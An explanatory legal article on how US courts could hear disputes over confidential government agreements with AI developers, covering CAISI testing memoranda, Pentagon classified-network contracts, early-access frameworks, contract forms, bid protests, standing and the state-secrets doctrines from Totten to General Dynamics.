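# Judicial Review of Disputes over Confidential Government Agreements with AI Developers

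## What agreements do governments make with AI developers, and what is secret about them?

Governments deal with the companies that build advanced AI models mostly by agreement. Officials test models before public release, run them on military networks and help choose which organisations receive them first. In the United States, nearly all of this rests on the consent of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rather than on a statute that compels it. Many of the terms are secret, and so is much of what officials learn or decide under them.

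A developer may think officials broke a promise, a rival may object to being shut out of a programme, or a citizen may want to read the agreement. Any of them may ask for judicial review, a court's examination of whether the government acted lawfully. In a loose sense, the term also covers suits over government contracts. A dispute is justiciable if a court is able and allowed to decide it. Deference is the weight a court gives to the government's judgment instead of deciding the point afresh. Secrecy affects both justiciability and deference, because a judge who cannot see an agreement may decline the case or accept the government's account of what the agreement means.

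Governments' arrangements with AI developers fall roughly into testing agreements, contracts for classified work, early-access deals and voluntary commitments. OpenAI has had dealings of all four kinds.

### Testing agreements

A testing agreement lets a government body examine a model, often before release. In the United States, that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The office began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and on 29 August 2024 it announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what the parties intend to do. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up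 a framework for access to major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The office also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways the companies could make their models safer.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Judging by NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these go further. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a public model refuse dangerous requests, so that evaluators can measure what the model can do without those limits. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of interagency experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified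 environments, whereas the Commerce Department had described CAISI's job as making voluntary agreements and leading *unclassified* evaluations of dangers such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements. NIST cited only the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan as reasons. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that these were the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither account includes the new wording.

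Six days after the signing, the link to the announcement returned a page-not-found message, and it later redirected to CAISI's site, according to the Reuters report *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026). The reason was unclear, and the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

A more consequential silence began in June, when administration officials reportedly directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed this from a Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed sources. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, responded with a letter asking the National Cyber Director and the head of the White House science office to let CAISI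 publish again wherever possible (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, treats the halt as fact and adds, citing two people familiar with CAISI's work, that testing continues. The evidence for the halt originates with anonymous sources, though nobody in these accounts denies it.

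Budd's main example of what the public stood to lose was CAISI's research on security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek's models are open, so anyone can download and test them. A pause on all model reports therefore affects research that is not covered by any promise of confidentiality to a developer.

Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute (AISI). By Transformer's count, it has almost six times CAISI's funding, which was about $15 million in 2026, and more than three times its staff. Neither body can order a developer to do anything. Transformer found that the published safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. Findings can reach the public through a developer's documentation even when the government body publishes nothing.

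The British government also publishes memoranda of understanding with developers. Its science and technology department signed one with Google DeepMind, published on 11 December 2025 as the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Writing for the company, Isaac and Larter (2025) presented it in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* as an expansion of joint research on safety and security. The UK government's earlier *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, from July 2025, includes plans for a new programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute (AISI). It closes with the words "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase leaves room for a separate binding agreement, perhaps an unpublished one, but doesn't show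 whether one exists.

### Contracts for classified systems

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks, which it calls Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purposes broadly (combining data, helping personnel make decisions in the field). The only substantive term it gives is that the use will be "lawful operational use".

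Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in a letter of 6 July to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, that Congress had received nothing more than this despite an earlier request. She argued that "lawful" excludes little, because no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare and the department regularly buys commercial datasets that contain Americans' personal data. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, and asked whether the terms were identical and whether the department had offered any company narrower terms than it had offered Anthropic. Anthropic had wanted to keep contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and its dispute with the Pentagon over them was already in court.

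OpenAI, one of the eight companies, had already published part of its agreement. It reached a deal for classified use in late February 2026 and printed what it called the relevant language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under that language, the department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On 2 March, after further talks, the company published an added clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance through commercially bought data. According to OpenAI, the deployment runs only in the cloud, with safety filters under the company's control, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement.

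It is hard to judge from outside how much those extracts settle. One worry is that the department could loosen the contract by loosening its own weapons policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not matter. The printed text does give a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but elsewhere it uses undated phrases such as "applicable law". A court would want the whole contract before deciding whether later changes apply, and the public has only the paragraphs that one party selected. Warren's letter raises another doubt, since she had to ask whether the February language was still in force in May.

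### Early access and voluntary commitments

Some deals concern who else may use a model, and when. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", roughly one with advanced abilities in cyberattack and defence. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select the partners who receive it early. Under the order's wording, the 30 days run up to the release to partners, which may come before the public release, though news reports usually describe the period as a review before public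 release. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

Such dealings were already under way that summer. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, a report for Fortune, writes that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. Transformer reports more bluntly that the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. Neither account cites any document that set the conditions. In June, the government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, which casts some doubt on how freely a developer agrees to anything afterwards.

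The White House finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August, an official told The Next Web, though Forlini reported that companies were still reviewing a draft on 4 August and that it was unclear whether the text was final. The administration does not plan to publish it. What the public knows comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly.
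- It excludes open models.
- During the 30 days the model sits in a high-security environment, access for employees is limited and detailed logs record who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, with no single office in charge.

Axios could not find out who the trusted partners would be, or whether any foreign government would qualify. Companies not invited to the meetings did not know the contents either.

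The same order produced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI tools find, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026. Agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source projects share vulnerability reports, and the clearinghouse sorts them and coordinates repairs, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). The Treasury runs it with the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reported that participation is voluntary and separate from the model reviews. It also warned companies that the main federal protections for sharing such information were then due to expire on 30 September.

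Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord is the most open of these commitments, because Trump posted the text online. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control the companies accepted: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The text contains no penalties or means of enforcement, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". The audit results may not be made public, because under the wording that IANS quoted in *Trump, tech giants sign 'super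 intelligence' accord*, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

### Four things that can be secret

People often call an agreement "secret" without saying which part is secret. This matters to a court because secrecy about different parts withholds different information that a judge might need.

**The existence of an agreement** can itself be secret. None of the arrangements above is secret in this sense, but that doesn't show such agreements are rare, because a catalogue can't include agreements nobody knows about. The testing agreements did not become secret when Commerce deleted its web page in May 2026, since the press had already reported them.

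The terms of an agreement are the part most often kept secret. The public knows that eight companies signed with the Pentagon, but has seen only one phrase of the terms in the announcement, plus OpenAI's extracts. It also knows that CAISI renegotiated the 2024 memoranda, but not what changed.

**What officials did or found under an agreement can be secret.** This includes CAISI's 40 or so evaluations and the military's uses of a model on a classified network. All of this could stay hidden even if the contract were entirely public. Someone who claimed that the Pentagon had used a model for forbidden surveillance would then know the rule but have no way to show a breach.

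**The reasons for a decision.** Officials have not explained why GPT-5.6 had to wait or why the May web page came down. Transformer portrays the June action against Anthropic's models as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, in which CAISI's technical findings seem to have had little effect. If that is right, the recorded reasons may differ from the actual ones, and a court that reviews only the written record would miss the difference.

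### Who controls the secrecy

Three grounds account for most official secrecy about these agreements, and a different party holds the key to each.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, lets authorised executive branch officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could be expected to damage national security. A developer cannot declassify such information, even if it consists of test results about the developer's own model. Executive Order 14409 classifies the process for measuring models' cyber abilities and lets the NSA's director decide which models it covers. According to The Next Web, the threshold is also classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". A company might therefore submit a model without knowing the threshold the government will apply.

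The developer's trade secrets include a model's internal files, its training methods and perhaps, before release, its weaknesses. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, and Order 14409 makes the government's access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. The developer can waive these protections at any time, at least for its own information.

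An agency may withhold its own internal deliberations, including drafts, advice and arguments that preceded a decision, on the theory that people advise more frankly when their advice will not be published. The protection does not normally cover the decision itself or rules the agency has adopted and applies. That limit matters for the framework on model review, which is not classified, according to The Next Web. Forlini could not establish whether the White House was withholding it for security reasons, to avoid comment from outside experts or for some other reason.

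A single document can fall under all three. A CAISI report on an unreleased model might contain classified findings about cyberattacks, technical details the developer considers proprietary, and a recommendation that officials had not yet accepted. Even if the developer agreed to publish its technical details, the agency and whoever classified the findings would still have to approve publishing the rest.

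## Are the agreements binding, and which court could hear a dispute?

Nobody can sue the United States without the consent of Congress, a rule called sovereign immunity. Congress has given that consent in several statutes, which assign different claims to different courts. A company that signs an agreement with CAISI or the Pentagon therefore has to work out whether the agreement is a binding contract and, if so, what kind. Outsiders can't tell this for several of the best-known AI agreements.

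### What turns a promise into a contract

The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a Pentagon tribunal for contractors' claims, restated the requirements for a binding contract when it rejected a company's $24 million claim for work it said it had done for the Army without a contract. According to Ward & Berry's *ASBCA Rejects Contractor's $24 Million Claim for "Gratis" Performance*, the company had to show that both sides intended to make a contract, that one accepted a clear offer from the other, that each gave something of value (consideration), and that the official involved had actual authority to commit the government. No contracting officer had awarded the company anything, and it had never sent the Army an invoice.

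Under the authority requirement, even a senior official's promise binds the government only if the official had the power to make it. Big Easy Studios rented space at a NASA plant in Louisiana under three short-term agreements and claimed that NASA had also agreed to a ten-year lease. The Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court in Washington that hears money claims against the United States, rejected the lease claim in 2026. PubK's *2026 A Contracting Oddity* (2026) explains that NASA's contracting officer had no power to grant long leases. Bloomberg Law's *NASA Knocks Out Breach Claims in Movie Making Contract Dispute* (2026) put the sum at stake at $2.4 million. Only a claim that NASA had breached its duty of good faith survived. An AI developer runs the same risk if it relies on a White House adviser's word about when it may release a model.

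An agreement can also fail to be a contract because it lacks consideration. A local government sued the Natural Resources Conservation Service over an agreement to clear debris, and argued that restoring the landscape would reduce the government's emergency spending in later floods. The court found that the government received no direct benefit, so there was no consideration, no contract and no jurisdiction, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *Court of Federal Claims Finds No Jurisdiction to Hear Cooperative Agreement Breach*. AI testing agreements seem more likely to have consideration, because officials learn directly what an unreleased model can do and the developer gets their feedback. If a testing agreement isn't a contract, the more likely reason is that the parties didn't intend it to be one.

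### The form of each agreement

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the two companies' original memoranda of understanding as not legally binding. That is a journalist's description, and a court would give more weight to the agreements' wording than to their title. A memorandum that only sets out plans for collaboration would fail the intent requirement. But a developer that hands over an unreleased model presumably wants a firm promise that nobody will leak it, and a confidentiality clause could bind the government even if the rest of the memorandum did not. The British memorandum with OpenAI is clearer because it disclaims legal force.

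Congress created a stronger form of agreement for joint research, the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise to a project with a company, but not money. Government lawyers have argued that a company cannot sue for damages under such a no-cost agreement. The Court of Federal Claims rejected that argument in 2010, in a case where a company said the Marine Corps had made food trademarks harder to market by disparaging the company in public. Crowell's *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA* (2010) reports that the court sent the claim to trial. In the later trial opinion, *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA*, Judge Firestone (2013) repeated that the CRADA was a contract.

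In another CRADA case, *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (2008), the parties went to trial in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims over which information about a munitions conveyor the agreement protected as proprietary. The judge found it inappropriate to rely on a website to show that the information was already generally available. An AI developer whose test results leaked could expect a similar argument about what was already public. It would also need to check who signed its agreement, because private contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. In *Demodulation, Inc. v. The United States* (2015), the court had to consider whether a company whose CRADA was signed by such a contractor had a contract with the United States at all.

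NIST used CRADAs for the research consortium it formed around CAISI's predecessor in 2024. It has not disclosed whether it used them for the 2026 testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* calls them only "security testing agreements", and the form of the renegotiated OpenAI and Anthropic agreements is also unclear. The form matters because a developer could probably sue for damages under a CRADA but probably not under a bare memorandum.

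The Pentagon often uses other transaction agreements. Congress created the category for NASA in 1958 and extended it to the Defense Department for research in 1989 and for prototypes in 1994. The current provisions, 10 U.S.C. 4021 and 4022, cover transactions other than contracts, cooperative agreements and grants, so these agreements are exempt from most purchasing rules. Defense officials made 496 of them in fiscal year 2017 and 4,391 in 2022, worth a total of $10.7 billion that year, according to figures Judge Bonilla compiled in *Raytheon Company v. United States* (2025).

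An agreement "other than" a contract may still be a contract. Bonilla thought the statute probably meant only *procurement* contracts, the kind agencies use to buy things. The Court of Federal Claims has also let the company Spectre seek more than $47 million for breach of a NASA agreement of this general type. Morrison Foerster's *Court of Federal Claims Asserts Jurisdiction Over OTA Claim* treats the ruling as direct precedent for damages suits, but criticises the judge for not explaining that "contract" has more than one meaning in the governing statute.

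In June 2025, OpenAI received a prototype other transaction agreement worth up to $200 million, of which the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, according to the award notice on HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. Anthropic, Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling in July, and Anthropic described its own as a prototype other transaction agreement. The form of the eight agreements for classified networks is undisclosed. The Pentagon's May 2026 announcement doesn't give it, and the clauses OpenAI published from its February deal would fit either a prototype agreement or an ordinary procurement contract.

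An ordinary procurement contract is the easiest to enforce. It follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, and normally includes a standard clause for resolving disputes.

It is less clear whether a developer's usage policy binds the government. When OpenAI announced its 2025 award, it wrote that all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies, but those policies bind the Pentagon only if the agreement incorporates them. Often the developer has no agreement with the government, because an agency gets the model as part of a product from a prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract. A supplier in that position can ordinarily sue the prime contractor but not the government.

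A 2024 decision of the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, opened a narrow way around this. Avue Technologies had licensed software to the Food and Drug Administration through someone else's contract, and the agency's order incorporated Avue's licence terms. In *Avue Technologies Corporation v. HHS* (Stark, 2024), the court held that a plausible claim to be party to a procurement contract was enough to get a hearing before a contract appeals board. It left the board to decide whether Avue was a party. But the ruling helps only a developer whose policy was incorporated into the government's order.

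### Suing for breach

In the Tucker Act, the United States consents to be sued on claims founded "upon any express or implied contract with the United States", words the U.S. Court of Federal Claims quoted in a 2013 case on small-business research contracts. Procurement contracts also fall under the Contract Disputes Act, which requires the company to submit its claim first to the contracting officer, who is either the official it accuses of breach or a colleague. If the officer denies the claim, the company can go to a contract appeals board within 90 days or to the Court of Federal Claims within a year. Dorsey's *Contract and Grant Terminations* (2025) gives six years as the general limit for other money claims.

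The court can offer little besides money. As Dorsey notes, it has no general authority to issue injunctions, which are orders to do or stop something, though it can declare the parties' rights in some disputes under the Contract Disputes Act. These remedies are poorly suited to the promises AI developers care about. A company that found the Pentagon using its model for forbidden surveillance would want the use to end, and it might struggle to prove a financial loss. OpenAI's control over its cloud deployment may protect it better in practice than its right to sue. A judge may also have to dismiss a valid contract claim because the agreement is secret.

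### Protests by a losing competitor

A rival has no contract to enforce, but it may be able to bring a bid protest, which challenges how an agency chose a supplier. The Court of Federal Claims can issue injunctions in these cases and award the cost of preparing a bid. Congress told the judges to give "due regard" to national defence and national security. The statute, 28 U.S.C. 1491(b)(1), requires a link to "a procurement or a proposed procurement", and judges have disagreed for years about whether other transaction agreements meet this requirement.

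In 2019, SpaceX challenged an Air Force program that offered seed money for rockets that could serve both private customers and the military. The Air Force planned to buy launches later in open competition. The Court of Federal Claims held that the seed money was not a procurement and transferred the case to a federal district court in California, which ruled against SpaceX. In 2020, a district court in Arizona held that a case brought by MD Helicopters belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog that also hears protests, had already dismissed the company's protest, because GAO will usually consider only whether an agency was wrong to use this kind of agreement. MD Helicopters never refiled in the Court of Federal Claims, so no tribunal ruled on its complaint. Solosky and McCarty (2025), in *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement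 or Proposed Procurement)*, warn that contractors who proceed without understanding the jurisdictional link will probably be shut out.

In February 2025, Bonilla ruled that Raytheon could protest losing its place in a programme to build an interceptor for hypersonic missiles. His test was whether the agreement is meant to give the government a direct benefit in products or services. Four months later, Hertling (2025) took a narrower view in *Telesto Group, LLC v. United States*. Telesto had competed with Accenture to build a prototype that would merge five Army business systems, and alleged that Accenture had faked part of a demonstration. Hertling held that a company may challenge the initial decision to use an other transaction agreement, or a decision to buy once prototyping is over, but nothing in between. He added that Telesto would have lost on the evidence anyway. WilmerHale's *The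 Telesto Decision* (2025) calls the approach novel and quotes Hertling's term for the gap, a "jurisdictional blackout".

Judge Philip Hadji refused to follow him in *Blue Water Autonomy, Inc. v. United States* on 29 October 2026. The Navy had $2.1 billion to spend on unmanned ships and had cut 25 competitors to seven. Only companies that won the prototype round could get the production work. National Law Review's *Can You Protest an Other Transaction?* reports that the government asked the judge to accept the Navy's label for the programme, "non-procurement", but he gave it no deference because the reach of the statute is a question for courts. Fox Rothschild's *Turn The Lights Back On* (2026) summarises his approach as probably allowing a protest if the agency has identified something it needs, the competition is a step towards getting it, and the agency wants it mainly for its own use.

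Hadji's reading makes more sense for AI because, under Hertling's, an agency could leave an excluded developer waiting until the prototype phase ended, when the models in the competition might be obsolete. But one trial judge does not bind another, and the Federal Circuit hasn't ruled, so a rival to OpenAI for a Pentagon prototype award could get a hearing or a dismissal depending on the judge. CAISI's testing agreements probably fall outside every version of the test, since CAISI examines models without choosing one to buy.

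### Challenging a decision instead of a contract

Federal district courts can review agency action under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside action that is unlawful or arbitrary but not award money damages. The action must generally be final. The Supreme Court explained in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that this means the agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences.

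Much of what officials do under voluntary AI agreements has trouble meeting this standard. A CAISI evaluation that finds a model dangerous doesn't by itself forbid its release. Classifying a model as a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409 may also have no legal effect if the developer is free to ignore the framework. A Commerce Department order blocking a release would qualify as final, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the APA, and the government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an "agency" under the Act, so if Trump personally picked the companies that got a model early, a challenger would have to sue the officials who carried out the choice.

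The APA does not offer another way to bring contract claims. Its consent to suit does not apply where another statute implicitly forbids the relief sought, and courts read the Tucker Act as forbidding district judges to order the government to perform its contracts. To decide whether a claim is contractual, courts look at the source of the claimed right and the relief sought. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in April 2025, when it let the Education Department stop paying teacher-training grants because the claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. A developer that claims the Pentagon breached their agreement can therefore seek only money, but it can ask a district judge for an injunction if it claims the Pentagon punished it unlawfully. Anthropic made this second kind of claim, based on statutes and the Constitution, when the Pentagon excluded it.

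The distinction is easy to blur, and government lawyers have an interest in where it is drawn. In Raytheon's case, they argued that a company unhappy with an other transaction agreement could seek an injunction in district court or damages for breach, but could not file a protest. Bonilla called that view oversimplified.

### Who has standing

Standing requires the person suing to have a personal stake. In federal courts, claimants must generally show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. A developer that is party to a contract rarely has difficulty showing this.

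A rival faces a stricter test in a bid protest. It must be an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest. Once bids are in, it must usually show that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the agency's error. The most relevant case involved Percipient.ai, an AI company that sells image-analysis software. It complained that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had ignored a legal preference for commercial products. It had not bid for the main contract and wanted to supply part of the work. A Federal Circuit panel allowed the protest in 2024, but the full court reversed that decision in 2025 and confined protests to actual or prospective bidders. Law360's *The 5 Most Important Bid Protest Decisions of 2025* (2026) includes the ruling. Developers that sell to the military mainly through prime contractors now have little chance of being able to protest.

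In a suit under the APA, a competitor can often establish standing by showing that it must compete on unequal terms. A company left out of the early-access programme might argue that officials gave its rivals a head start. It would still need a final agency action to challenge and a statute whose purposes cover its interests.

Members of the public have the weakest position. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Richardson* (1974) that a taxpayer could not sue to make the government publish the CIA's spending, because he shared his grievance with everyone else. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it held that lawyers and journalists who feared surveillance lacked standing because they couldn't show it was certain to happen. An American who suspects that the Pentagon is using an AI model on their data would face the same problem, and the secrecy would make it worse. They also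 can't easily sue to enforce OpenAI's clause against domestic surveillance, since outsiders can enforce a government contract only if the parties meant to benefit them directly, and courts rarely find that they did. Someone who requests the agreement itself and is refused does have standing, because Congress gave everyone a right to request federal records.

| Legal form or decision | Likely claimant | Court | Available remedy |
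|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Developer | Probably none, unless a clause such as confidentiality is binding; then the Court of Federal Claims | Damages at most |
| CRADA | Developer or research partner | Court of Federal Claims | Damages |
| Other transaction agreement, breach | Developer that signed it | Court of Federal Claims | Damages |
| Other transaction agreement, award | Losing competitor | Court of Federal Claims, though judges disagree | Injunction or cost of the bid |
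| Procurement contract, breach | Contractor, after a claim to the contracting officer | Contract appeals board or Court of Federal Claims | Damages, sometimes a declaration of rights |
| Procurement contract, award | Losing bidder | GAO or Court of Federal Claims | Recommendation from GAO; injunction or cost of the bid from the court |
| Usage policy passed on by a prime contractor | Developer | Ordinary courts, against the prime contractor; perhaps a contract appeals board if the government's order incorporates the policy | Damages |
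| Final agency decision that rests on a statute | Developer or excluded rival | Federal district court | Order setting the decision aside, no damages |
| Refusal to release an agreement | Anyone who requested it | Federal district court | Order to disclose |

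## Can a court refuse a case because the agreement is secret?

Yes, an American judge must dismiss a suit that depends on a secret espionage agreement with the government, without asking whether the government broke its promise. This rule, called the Totten bar, applies at the start of a case, before the parties exchange documents. Under a related rule from 2011, a court can also refuse to resolve a dispute over a publicly known contract if the facts needed to decide it are military secrets. AI developers are more likely to face the 2011 rule, because the government has announced many of its agreements with them but keeps much of the work secret.

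### The unpaid spies

William A. Lloyd spent the Civil War behind Confederate lines as a Union spy. His estate claimed that President Lincoln had hired him in July 1861, for $200 a month, to count troops, obtain plans of forts and report back. After the war, the government reimbursed only his expenses. Totten, the estate's administrator, sued in the Court of Claims, a forerunner of the Court of Federal Claims. The judges found that Lloyd had done the work, but they split evenly on whether Lincoln had the power to make the contract, so the claim failed.

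In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a wartime President could hire secret agents and order their pay, but it rejected a claim by the estate of William Lloyd for pay under a secret spying contract with President Lincoln. "Our objection is not to the contract, but to the action upon it," Justice Field wrote. He reasoned that Lloyd and Lincoln must both have understood that their lips were to be "for ever sealed", and that a trial might expose the whole service and the officials involved. The publicity of a lawsuit would itself breach such a contract, so nobody could sue to enforce it. An agent who felt underpaid had to ask for more from the department's contingent fund, and the officials who ran the fund would decide.

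More than a century later, a married couple tried to get around the rule with a different legal argument. They sued as John and Jane Doe and said that he had been a senior diplomat of a hostile country, and that the CIA had persuaded them to stay in their posts and spy and had promised them financial and personal security for life. They later defected and became US citizens. The CIA paid a stipend, reduced it as John's salary rose and eventually stopped it with his agreement. He lost his job in 1997, couldn't find another because of CIA limits on the work he could do, and asked the agency to resume the stipend. It refused, and he lost two internal appeals.

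The Does went beyond a breach of contract claim, arguing that the CIA had denied them the fair procedure the Constitution requires and could not go back on a promise they had relied on. The lower courts let the case proceed because they thought the government could object to particular evidence as it came up. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005). Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the type of legal claim makes no difference if its success depends on the existence of a secret espionage relationship.

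In Tenet v. Doe (2005), Chief Justice Rehnquist thought it was too risky to make the government object to disclosure case by case. A judge might overrule an objection and expose a source's relationship with the CIA, and even a small chance of that could scare off other sources. Outsiders might also take each objection as a sign that the person suing really had worked for the agency. Former agents could threaten to sue just to get a settlement, a tactic known as graymail.

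Rehnquist also had to explain why the Court had let a former CIA employee sue the agency for discrimination in 1988. That man used a false name too, but the CIA admitted that he had worked there, so only his identity was secret. A developer whose work for the government is public knowledge differs in the same way from one whose work officials will neither confirm nor deny.

### The aircraft nobody could litigate

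In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, which later became part of Boeing, to develop the A-12, a carrier-based stealth aircraft. The contract had a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years late and were spending $120 million to $150 million a month. They offered to absorb a $1.5 billion loss if the Navy would reimburse their costs instead of paying a fixed price. The Navy cancelled the contract for default in January 1991.

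The companies had spent $3.88 billion by then, and the Navy had paid them $2.68 billion in instalments. It demanded about $1.35 billion of that back, for work it had never accepted. The companies sued, arguing that the government already knew how to build stealth aircraft, from the Air Force's B-2 and F-117A, and had failed to share this "superior knowledge". Under the Federal Circuit's case law, such a failure could excuse their default.

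Testing the argument meant finding out what the government knew. Officials gave ten members of the companies' legal team access to secret information about the two aircraft, and four of them saw the most sensitive parts. Witnesses still let secrets slip at two depositions in 1993, and copies of one transcript circulated widely for a month before security officials noticed. The Air Force then warned that even harmless-seeming questions could expose covert programmes. The trial judge stopped the inquiry. He thought that each side could make a persuasive case but that any ruling would be "a sham" with so many decisive facts hidden.

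The lower courts upheld the default, so the companies lost partly because they could not present their defence. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that this was unfair. If secrecy prevents a court from hearing a plausible defence, the claim it answers must also fail. He borrowed the remedy from the spy cases and left the parties where they stood when they filed suit. The government argued that the companies were already officially in default at that point and owed the government money. Scalia replied that the parties' positions depended on who held the funds and property.

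The companies therefore kept the $2.68 billion and bore the remaining $1.2 billion of their costs. The government could not recover its $1.35 billion. Scalia called the result "rough, very rough, equity". The Court also sent back to the Federal Circuit the question of whether the government had any duty to share highly classified knowledge. If there was no such duty, the defence would fail for an ordinary legal reason and the government's claim might revive.

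Suppose an AI developer agrees to build a model that finds flaws in an adversary's weapons software. It has spent $70 million and received $40 million when the Pentagon cancels for late delivery and demands the $40 million back. The developer says officials hid what they had learned from an earlier classified project, and it has some evidence. The judge finds that the court can't settle this claim without exposing that project. The Pentagon then can't recover the $40 million, and the developer can't recover the other $30 million it spent.

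Suppose the Pentagon had instead paid $70 million in advance, and the developer had spent $40 million when the dispute could no longer be tried. The developer would keep the unspent $30 million even if it really was late, because the outcome depends entirely on who held the money.

Scalia's reasoning about property suggests that a developer that has already installed its model on a classified government network could not use the contract to get the files back. A developer that runs the model in a cloud it controls would still have the model and could switch it off.

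The rule is narrow, and Scalia called it "the option of last resort". It applies only where both sides have enough evidence to get to trial and too many of the relevant facts are secret for a reliable judgment. A judge can still decide the parts of a dispute that don't depend on the secrets. If the government had cancelled the A-12 for two separate reasons, and secrecy had kept the companies from answering just one of them, the court could have ruled on the other.

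### How far the bar reaches

The Totten bar applies to more than spy cases. In 1981 the Supreme Court used it against environmental groups that had no agreement with the government. They wanted the Navy to publish an environmental impact statement for a site in Hawaii where it allegedly planned to store nuclear weapons. Because the Navy could neither admit nor deny the plan, the Court refused to examine whether the Navy had obeyed environmental law.

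In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), men who said the CIA had secretly flown them to detention and torture sued a company that had allegedly provided flight planning and logistics. They argued that the bar applied only to espionage agreements, and only when a party to the agreement sued. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected both limits. It held that the bar applies whenever the "very subject matter" of a suit is a state secret, and that a lawsuit by an outsider can reveal a secret agreement just as a lawsuit by a party can.

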